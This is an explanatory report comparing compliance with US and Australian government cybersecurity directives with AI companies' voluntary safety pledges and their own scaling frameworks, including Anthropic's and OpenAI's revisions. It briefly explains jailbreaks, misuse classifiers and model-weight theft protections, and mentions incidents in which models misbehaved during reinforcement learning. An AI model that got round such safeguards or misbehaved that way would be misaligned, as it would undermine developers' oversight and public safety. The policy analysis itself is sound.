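Email sender addresses are easy to forge, so a criminal can send a message that seems to come from a government department. The owner of an internet domain can block most such forgeries with a standard called DMARC, by publishing a policy for how other mail systems should handle messages that fail an authenticity check. The policy "none" leaves the decision to the receiving system, "quarantine" sends the message to the junk folder, and "reject" blocks it.

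In October 2017, DHS's *BOD 18-01* gave agencies 90 days to publish at least a "none" record for every domain and a year to move to "reject". It also gave them 120 days to make all public websites use encrypted connections and switch off outdated encryption methods. Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and, from day 60, report progress every 30 days until they finished.

*US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (eWeek) quotes a specialist who said the first step, publishing a DMARC record, could take five minutes. By July 2018 the share of federal domains with any DMARC record had risen from 20 to 87 per cent, according to MeriTalk (2018). Setting the policy to "reject" is harder, because an agency that hasn't found every legitimate sender, including outside services that send email for it, will block its own messages. The share of domains with full protection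 rose from 4 per cent when DHS issued the order to about 31 per cent by June 2018.

Two companies that sell email protection counted the domains again at the October deadline. Agari found at least 74 per cent set to "reject", up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier (Fortra, *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*, 2018). Valimail put compliance at 57 per cent. Even the lower count is a large improvement for one year, though neither is close to the 100 per cent the order required.

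By May 2019 agencies had completed between about 83 and 99 per cent of the work on each email and web requirement across all their domains. Yet only six of the 83 agencies that GAO could analyse, or 7 per cent, had met every requirement on every domain. The number was also six in October 2018, but since then three agencies had reached full compliance and three had lost it. An agency can lose full compliance by adding a new website with the wrong settings.

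By the strictest measure, this directive looks worse than the Essential Eight, where 22 per cent of bodies passed overall. But that measure is especially hard for large agencies to pass, because a single bad setting on any email domain or web host was enough to fail. One of the 12 agencies that GAO studied closely had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. The results for individual requirements better show how much protection the directive brought.

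Some failures were also outside the agencies' control. The order required them to disable an old encryption method called 3DES, but more than 50 agencies used email suppliers that did not let them do so. DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline and began negotiating with the suppliers itself. At least two of GAO's 12 agencies fell short for other reasons, since nine were not fully compliant in May 2019 and only seven had the 3DES problem.

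### Five directives and their deadlines

GAO found that agencies had missed deadlines under four of the five directives.

| Directive | Task and deadline | Result | How CISA checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, critical flaws | Fix each critical flaw found by scans within 30 days | 58% on time in the first year, 87% in the second, 85% in the third, 61% in the fourth | Scans |
| 2016, network devices | Secure vulnerable firewalls and similar equipment within 45 days | About half of devices within six months; all by October 2018 | Agencies' reports |
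| 2017, Kaspersky | Find the Russian company's products within 30 days and begin removing them within 90 | All agencies free of them by April 2018 | Agencies' reports |
| 2017, email and websites | Change settings within 90 days to one year | 83–99% complete on each requirement by May 2019 | Scans |
| 2018, most valuable systems | Fix serious weaknesses within 30 days of an assessment | 36 of 196 on time; 75 still open in October 2019 | Agencies' reports |

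Before the 2015 directive, agencies had no deadline for fixing critical flaws. The median time to fix one fell from 16 days in the first year to six in the second. It rose to 11 in the fourth, and DHS blamed the increase on a 35-day government shutdown that sent many of the responsible staff home. Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time.

The Kaspersky order was the only directive in GAO's review with no missed deadlines, and it required little of most agencies, since 10 of the 12 reviewed reported having none of the products. The directive on agencies' most valuable systems was much harder to meet. Assessors often found problems such as poorly separated networks, which can take long-term planning, new equipment and testing to fix, and one agency expected to need more than a year. DHS itself completed only 73 of the 142 assessments it was supposed to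 carry out in the 2019 fiscal year.

Agencies said they missed deadlines mainly because of outdated systems that were expensive to update or replace, a lack of specialised expertise, and the complexity of DMARC. These reasons resemble the explanations for failures under the broader standards. A directive evidently does not remove such obstacles, but agencies may face fewer of them when the directive is narrow.

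Results based on agencies' reports are also less certain. CISA reported that every agency had completed the network device order by October 2018, but two of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed could not show that they had. GAO recommended that DHS check a selection of these reports, focusing on the greatest risks, and DHS agreed.

### The 2021 list of exploited flaws

In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using and required agencies to fix each one by a deadline. The directive applied to systems inside agency networks as well as those on the internet. According to The Stack, agencies had two weeks to fix flaws reported that year and up to six months to fix older ones.

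The catalogue made the task smaller by listing only a small fraction of known flaws. It took until 2023 to pass 1,000 entries, while researchers and companies disclosed more than 25,000 new flaws in 2022 alone. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a standard identification number, credible evidence shows that attackers are using it, and a patch or other effective remedy exists. CISA therefore never orders agencies to fix a flaw that has no known remedy, although the remedy may still be difficult to install.

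When the catalogue reached 1,000 entries, officials reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of the listed flaws and that the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 per cent (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*). The share fell by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were not bound by the directive.

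This comparison is some of the best evidence that an order has an effect beyond that of information alone. Both groups could see the same catalogue and received scans, but only the federal agencies had to act. If the federal agencies had improved at the same rate as the other group, their share of long-exposed flaws would have fallen to 69 per cent of its starting value rather than 28 per cent. But the groups differ in other ways. For example, federal agencies have a dashboard that shows their open flaws, and they may have larger security teams than a small city.

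CISA was also judging its own programme, and it did not give the starting shares, so a 72 per cent fall could mean a drop from 50 per cent of flaws to 14 per cent, or from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. We also can't tell from the figure how many flaws agencies fixed on time, since 45 days is three times the 15-day limit that Goldstein and colleagues gave for internet-facing systems. Goldstein and colleagues also reported that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Some of that gap would probably exist without a directive, because a flaw that criminals are using attracts attention anyway.

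Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies therefore improved without fines or budget cuts.

In June 2026 CISA updated these rules and shortened the deadline for the most serious flaws to three days, partly because attackers now use AI, according to Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026). In return, agencies can put off fixing lower-risk flaws. If they can't fix a flaw in time, they may disable the equipment or take it off the internet. Agencies must also keep their systems open to CISA's scans and confirm every quarter which of their addresses are exposed to the internet (CISA, 2026). In October, agencies had only days to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites,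 according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

### Australia's scans

ASD's quarterly scans are similar, and each government body receives a report on its own results. The share of Australian government domains with effective protection against forged email rose from 5 per cent in 2018 to 85 per cent by May 2025.

For each of three other measures from the same scans, ASD reports the share of domains, servers or websites that pass, and the share of bodies with a pass rate of at least 90 per cent.

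| Measure | Domains, servers or sites, May 2023 | May 2025 | Bodies, May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against forged email | 65% | 85% | 49% | 52% |
| Email encryption | 35% | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| Website encryption | 35% | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Actively maintained websites | 91% | 93% | 74% | 75% |

The 85 per cent figure overstates how widespread good practice is. Most of the recent rise came from a few bodies that own many domains, and only about half of all bodies protect at least 90 per cent of theirs. Progress was also slower than in the United States, where agencies went from under 10 per cent to between 57 and 74 per cent in a year. The American standard was stricter too, requiring "reject" while ASD also accepts "quarantine". ASD recommends the protection, whereas DHS ordered it and set a deadline, which probably explains part of the difference in speed.

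Website encryption shows most clearly that outside measurement is not enough. ASD measured it in the same way and told each body what was wrong, yet the share of servers that passed was only about a third in both 2023 and 2025. ASD attributes the small fall in that share mainly to finding more badly configured servers. The fall from 9 to 4 per cent of bodies is less certain, because ASD (2024) had reported no change in the share of bodies between 2023 and 2024, but both figures are very low.

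A server can encrypt its traffic and still fail the test. To pass, it has to offer an encrypted connection, redirect visitors to it, instruct browsers to keep using it, and refuse both weak encryption methods and old versions of the protocol. Email protection depends on one record per domain, so there are fewer ways to fail. The American order covered many of the same website settings, and agencies completed at least 83 per cent of the work on each. GAO counted the settings separately, so its figures are not directly comparable with Australia's 32 per cent, which counts only servers that passed the whole test. If 83 per cent of websites met each of the American order's four web requirements, as few as 32 per cent might have met all four.

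In Australia, 96 per cent of the bodies under the government's security framework had joined ASD's Cyber Security Partnership Program by 30 June 2024, just before membership became compulsory on 8 July. By June 2025 the figure was 99 per cent, so the mandate can account for only about three more bodies out of 102. Joining a programme is also much less work than securing a network.

### Whether the met requirements were simply easier

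The table compares two requirements that agencies largely met or made good progress on with three that they mostly did not meet. The cost entries are rough judgements based on the kind of work involved.

| | Email protection, US | Listed flaws, US | Website encryption, Australia | Event logging, US | Essential Eight, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One record per domain | Named flaws | Several settings per server | Logs from many systems | Eight strategies across the network |
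| Main cost | Staff time | Staff time, some replacements | Staff time | Storage and software | Staff, software and new systems |
| Clarity | Exact | Exact | Exact | Detailed, with many parts | Detailed, partly vague |
| Outside measurement | Frequent scans | Scans of internet-facing systems | Quarterly scans | GAO's review at the deadline | Rare |
| Deadline | 90 days to a year | Mostly weeks | None from ASD | Two years | In force since July 2022 |
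| Dependence on legacy IT | Low | Moderate | Some | Unclear | High |

Ease clearly explains a lot of the compliance. Of the federal domains set to "reject" around the 2018 deadline, 60 per cent were "defensive" domains that send no email, according to MediaPost's *U.S. Agencies Comply As DMARC Email Deadline Nears*. An agency can block all mail from such a domain without risk of losing its own messages. The directive on the most valuable systems had the same legal force as the email order, yet agencies fixed only 18 per cent of the weaknesses on time.

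But ease cannot explain why the results changed when they did. DMARC was no harder to adopt in 2016 than in 2018, yet very few agencies used it fully until DHS ordered them to. The improvement was large even without the defensive domains. If those domains made up 60 per cent of Agari's 74 per cent, about 30 per cent of all federal domains both sent email and had full protection, which is about three times the share that had used "reject" at all a year earlier. The catalogue of exploited flaws supports the same conclusion, since agencies ordered to fix the flaws improved more than organisations that faced the same flaws without an order.

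The more successful American directives combined a small, exact task with a near date and frequent checks. DHS also gave practical help, such as DMARC training. An exact requirement and regular scans were not enough for website encryption in Australia, and a compulsory deadline was not enough for event logging in the United States. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed, particularly because the features tend to occur together. For instance, a small task is easier to describe exactly, and a setting that faces the internet is easier to scan.

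Most security work takes place inside networks, where outside scans don't reach. Since 2012, DHS has supplied agencies with tools to monitor their internal systems, and 22 of the 23 largest civilian agencies said these had helped them reduce known flaws and insecure settings. However, GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) found that 21 of the 23 had not fully implemented the tools for network security and data protection. Several blamed a lack of guidance from CISA, and seven said data errors hindered automated reporting, so staff had to correct the data by hand.

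## What AI companies did with their voluntary pledges

Governments wrote the security rules described so far and required agencies and contractors to follow them, whereas AI companies made their first safety promises to governments voluntarily. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024.

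The companies promised to have both employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming). They also pledged to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Their other pledges were to publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

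The pledge was three pages long and set no deadline. The White House announced that the companies would undertake the commitments "immediately", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Nobody was assigned to check whether they did, and the pledge carried no penalty. These details come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

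### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording of each from the eight commitments. They looked for answers only in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

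The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent) and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped to sell the product. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. All 16 also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, although half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any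 commitment.

Of the eight promises, the one to protect model weights is the closest to a security baseline, and companies scored worst on it. The study scored each company on three criteria: whether it has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two criteria, and no company met all three. The study reports the average as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits the companies' individual scores.

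### Silence and inaction

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises and still score badly. It is hard to believe that a company of Nvidia's size has no control over who can copy its unreleased models, so some of the zeros on weight security must mean that companies did not disclose their defences. They have a decent reason not to, but it does not fully justify their silence, because at least one company met each of the three criteria with a public statement. The promise on weight security hardly applied to some signatories, since they mostly use models that others have built.

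The method can also overstate companies' compliance. Companies earn the point for weight security based on their own accounts of their practices, which nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53 per cent therefore measures how much of the pledge companies publicly said they were carrying out. The share they actually carried out could be higher or lower.

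It is also unclear how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The study has no scores from before July 2023, and the researchers suspect that the companies that signed first may have been those whose practices already matched the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The six are also some of the largest companies, with the most staff to document their practices.

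### The promise made in Seoul

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

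Those agreements were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea secured from 16 companies on 21 May 2024. Four more companies joined later. Unlike the White House pledge, these commitments had a deadline, and each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them and what it would do if it couldn't. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case, and to explain publicly any change in their approach (UK government).

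The commitments again had no penalty for breaking them and no one to check whether companies kept them. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who would assess this.

Only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, 12 had. One of them, xAI, had issued only a draft before August 2025, so between four and 11 of the 20 signatories met the February 2025 deadline with a finished framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* groups the signatories as follows.

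| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Had not published one (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

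The same six companies had still not published a framework in 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues last revised the list in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Some may have published one since. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France. France is also the home country of Mistral, another of the six.

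Sixty per cent is much better than the 22 per cent of Australian bodies that reached the required level on the Essential Eight, but publishing a document is the easiest part of compliance. Most of the Australian bodies had a written cybersecurity strategy too.

The companies' most serious promise was to stop both development and deployment if they could not control the risk. By METR's count in December 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

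At the end of 2024, Meta, Cohere and Nvidia all scored zero on the White House pledge on model weights. A year later, all three had frameworks that covered the security of weights, but a written policy is poor evidence that the security exists.

### Grading the 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the quality of all 12 written frameworks against 65 criteria, scoring each criterion from 0 (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100 per cent (exemplary). One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers read only the frameworks, so the scores don't cover what companies do in practice or publish elsewhere.

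Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median (%) | Best company (%) | Best passages combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known and unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | 16 | 32 | 47 |
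| Analysing risks | How much risk the company accepts, and measurable thresholds | 17 | 28 | 39 |
| Treating risks | Security, limits on use, evidence that safeguards work | 21 | 41 | 54 |
| Governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision, who audits it | 20 | 49 | 75 |
| **Overall** | | 18 | 34 | 54 |

The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under this framework, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses measurable signs that the risk is rising and ties each one to a measurable level of protection. For instance, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, the company has to raise its security to a matching standard or stop work on the model. A senior executive is responsible for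 managing risk, and internal auditors check that the company follows its own rules.

Very little of this appears in the frameworks. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic was the only company to describe a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and the median score for having one was zero.

The grades measure companies against 65 criteria that none of them had agreed to, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it broke two-thirds of its promises. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since older industries developed their methods over decades, often after accidents. The graders also had ties to the standard and to one of the companies. Siméon Campos, the standard's lead author, took part in the grading,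 and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The graders disclosed the work for G42 and published the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The last column of the table weakens the objection about youth, because it shows that a company could score three times the median using only passages that its competitors have already published. The gap is widest in governance, where the least new science is needed and where a step such as appointing an auditor requires no new research.

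Some companies weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes publicly. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or has lowered its standard.

### The case for voluntary pledges

The simplest argument for voluntary pledges is speed. METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company published one that September. Legislators would have needed longer, and no single legislature could have bound companies in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, as the Seoul pledge tried to do. The pledge's results across countries are disappointing. All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu) and the Emirati institute are among the six that published nothing, though G42, also Emirati, did publish a framework.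 DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

Companies also wanted to be free to change their safety practices as they learned more. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the Seoul commitments' emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and Brad Smith of Microsoft said that companies would have to keep adapting their frameworks. This was reasonable, given that there were still no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a model's abilities to it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted. A law passed in 2023 might have required the wrong tests. Detailed requirements can fail if they are written too early or too ambitiously. The White House withdrew the American logging rule, for example, after most agencies had failed to meet it.

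The argument works well for capability thresholds but badly for the commitments on which companies scored lowest. On the White House pledge, they scored worst on securing model weights and second worst, with an average of 34 per cent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Software companies have run such reward schemes for years, and restricting access to valuable files is an even older practice. Learning in public also requires companies to publish what they have learned. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report, six months after each pledge, what they had done about every item.

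The third argument is that voluntary practice gave legislators something to copy. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the Seoul commitments would help to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". This has largely come true, as California and the European Union have since built rules around the frameworks that companies were already writing. It is probably the pledges' best achievement. It also supports the view of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul agreement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

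### The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments have still kept collecting pledges. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the first list of signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

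The developers' firmest promise is to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and when only their own staff use them. They also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They qualify their support for outside testing much more heavily, offering it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that it is complying.

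Companies and governments together agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help with the silence that Wang and colleagues ran into. They committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents, but on the details they only recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. This commitment is strongly worded, but its force depends on each country having such standards.

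None of these promises has a deadline, so the Paris Call is weaker in that respect than the Seoul commitments of two and a half years earlier. It also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc). The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits the word "verification". The signatories assigned nobody to verify their own promises. Mistral, one of the companies that signed, was still on the 2026 list of those that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

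## AI companies' own safety frameworks when a model reached their limits

An AI company can publish a safety framework with little effort or expense. Following it becomes harder when a model approaches a threshold, because the company may have to pay for safeguards, postpone a release or stop training while its competitors carry on. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all had to decide how closely to follow their own rules. They disclose different amounts, so the one with the most known lapses is not necessarily the least careful.

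### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force in May 2025, a model crossed a threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had to make the model hard to misuse and its weights hard to steal. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

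Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before releasing it on 22 May 2025, although the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic called this a proactive step, but its own rule for doubtful cases largely required it.

To limit misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about weapons. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights. Staff computers could run only approved programs, a restriction that is also one of Australia's Essential Eight strategies. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit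 gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

Anthropic therefore had the measures in place when its policy required them, unlike most of the government bodies in the earlier sections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards because it expected a future model to need them, although its latest model at the time did not. However, most of the evidence that Anthropic met the standard comes from the company itself, and the standard had just changed.

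### The change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It described this in its log of policy changes as a "minor revision". The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, defining a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

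Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons scenario behind the standard involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It also said that employees did not affect the risk much because few of them could steal a model.

The first reason is fairly good. The second is weaker, because a single thief could be enough, and a stolen copy would run without Anthropic's classifiers. The timing is also awkward, because outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, though it did not say so. Some of its controls, such as two-person approval, protect against insiders, and it promised to keep improving them.

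Seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said thresholds did not come in neat groups and the promise added unnecessary complexity. The policy still required Anthropic to check that the model did not need safeguards beyond ASL-3, but the company had not yet written the details of the next level.

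### When Anthropic must stop, before and after February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The most important change was to what it would do if it could not make a model safe enough.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Withdraw a model that needs ASL-3 if neither ASL-3 nor an equally protective interim measure is in place | Delay if Anthropic is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker |
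| Training | Pause training of equally or more capable models until ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | Delay in the same two situations |
| Stored weights | Delete them if neither the security standard nor an interim measure protects them adequately | No such rule |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board | The same two people, but the board must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose |

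The new commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the February version defined as those able to achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress. A model that crossed only the weapons threshold would not trigger them. Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model, but no longer said it would withdraw the model if the safeguards failed.

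The two situations also leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to building a highly capable model, and one competitor has poor safeguards. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. A commitment to stop would matter most in this kind of race.

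#### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It said that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the tests had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had reported that security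 against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the promise openly. But the old policy already required it to stop if safeguards proved impossible, and a company can always stop. The obstacle was that stopping alone would have hurt it commercially and strategically. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the commitment before a model had tested it.

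Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies and wants stricter rules.

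Defence contractors who reported their own scores faced pressure similar to what Karnofsky describes, because their contracts could depend on those scores. Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing most of the consequences of a model crossing the threshold. It could instead have kept those consequences and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed it.

Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety frameworks once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic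 Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these measures were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

#### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next four and a half months, and some of the changes strengthened it. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also said that it remained free to pause in situations where the policy did not require it. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such situations. An outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken this statement, because it only describes the company's attitude.

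Other changes loosened the policy or are harder to judge. In the February version, Anthropic promised the full text of each risk report to all staff with regular clearance. The July version guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees and provides a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic justified this change by citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company argued that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. That reason is coherent, but two redefinitions in four months make it hard for outsiders to tell how close a model is to the limit.

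### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors ten months before Anthropic did. The April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

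The public announcement is a useful condition because it should prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards unnoticed. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the other conditions hold. Each company in turn can also argue that one more risky model adds little to the danger. If they all accept this argument, the least careful developer can end up lowering the standard for all of them.

OpenAI has also followed its framework even when doing so had drawbacks. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as having reached the "High" threshold for biology. It had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done in May. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether it followed the framework for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, because they interpret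 the framework's wording differently.

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson was unusually well placed to know how OpenAI reached its safety judgements, but his complaint about its culture does not show that the company broke a particular rule.

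Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The reports suggest that companies will sometimes accept a delay, but they come from the companies themselves.

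### Late documents at Google and a numerical limit at xAI

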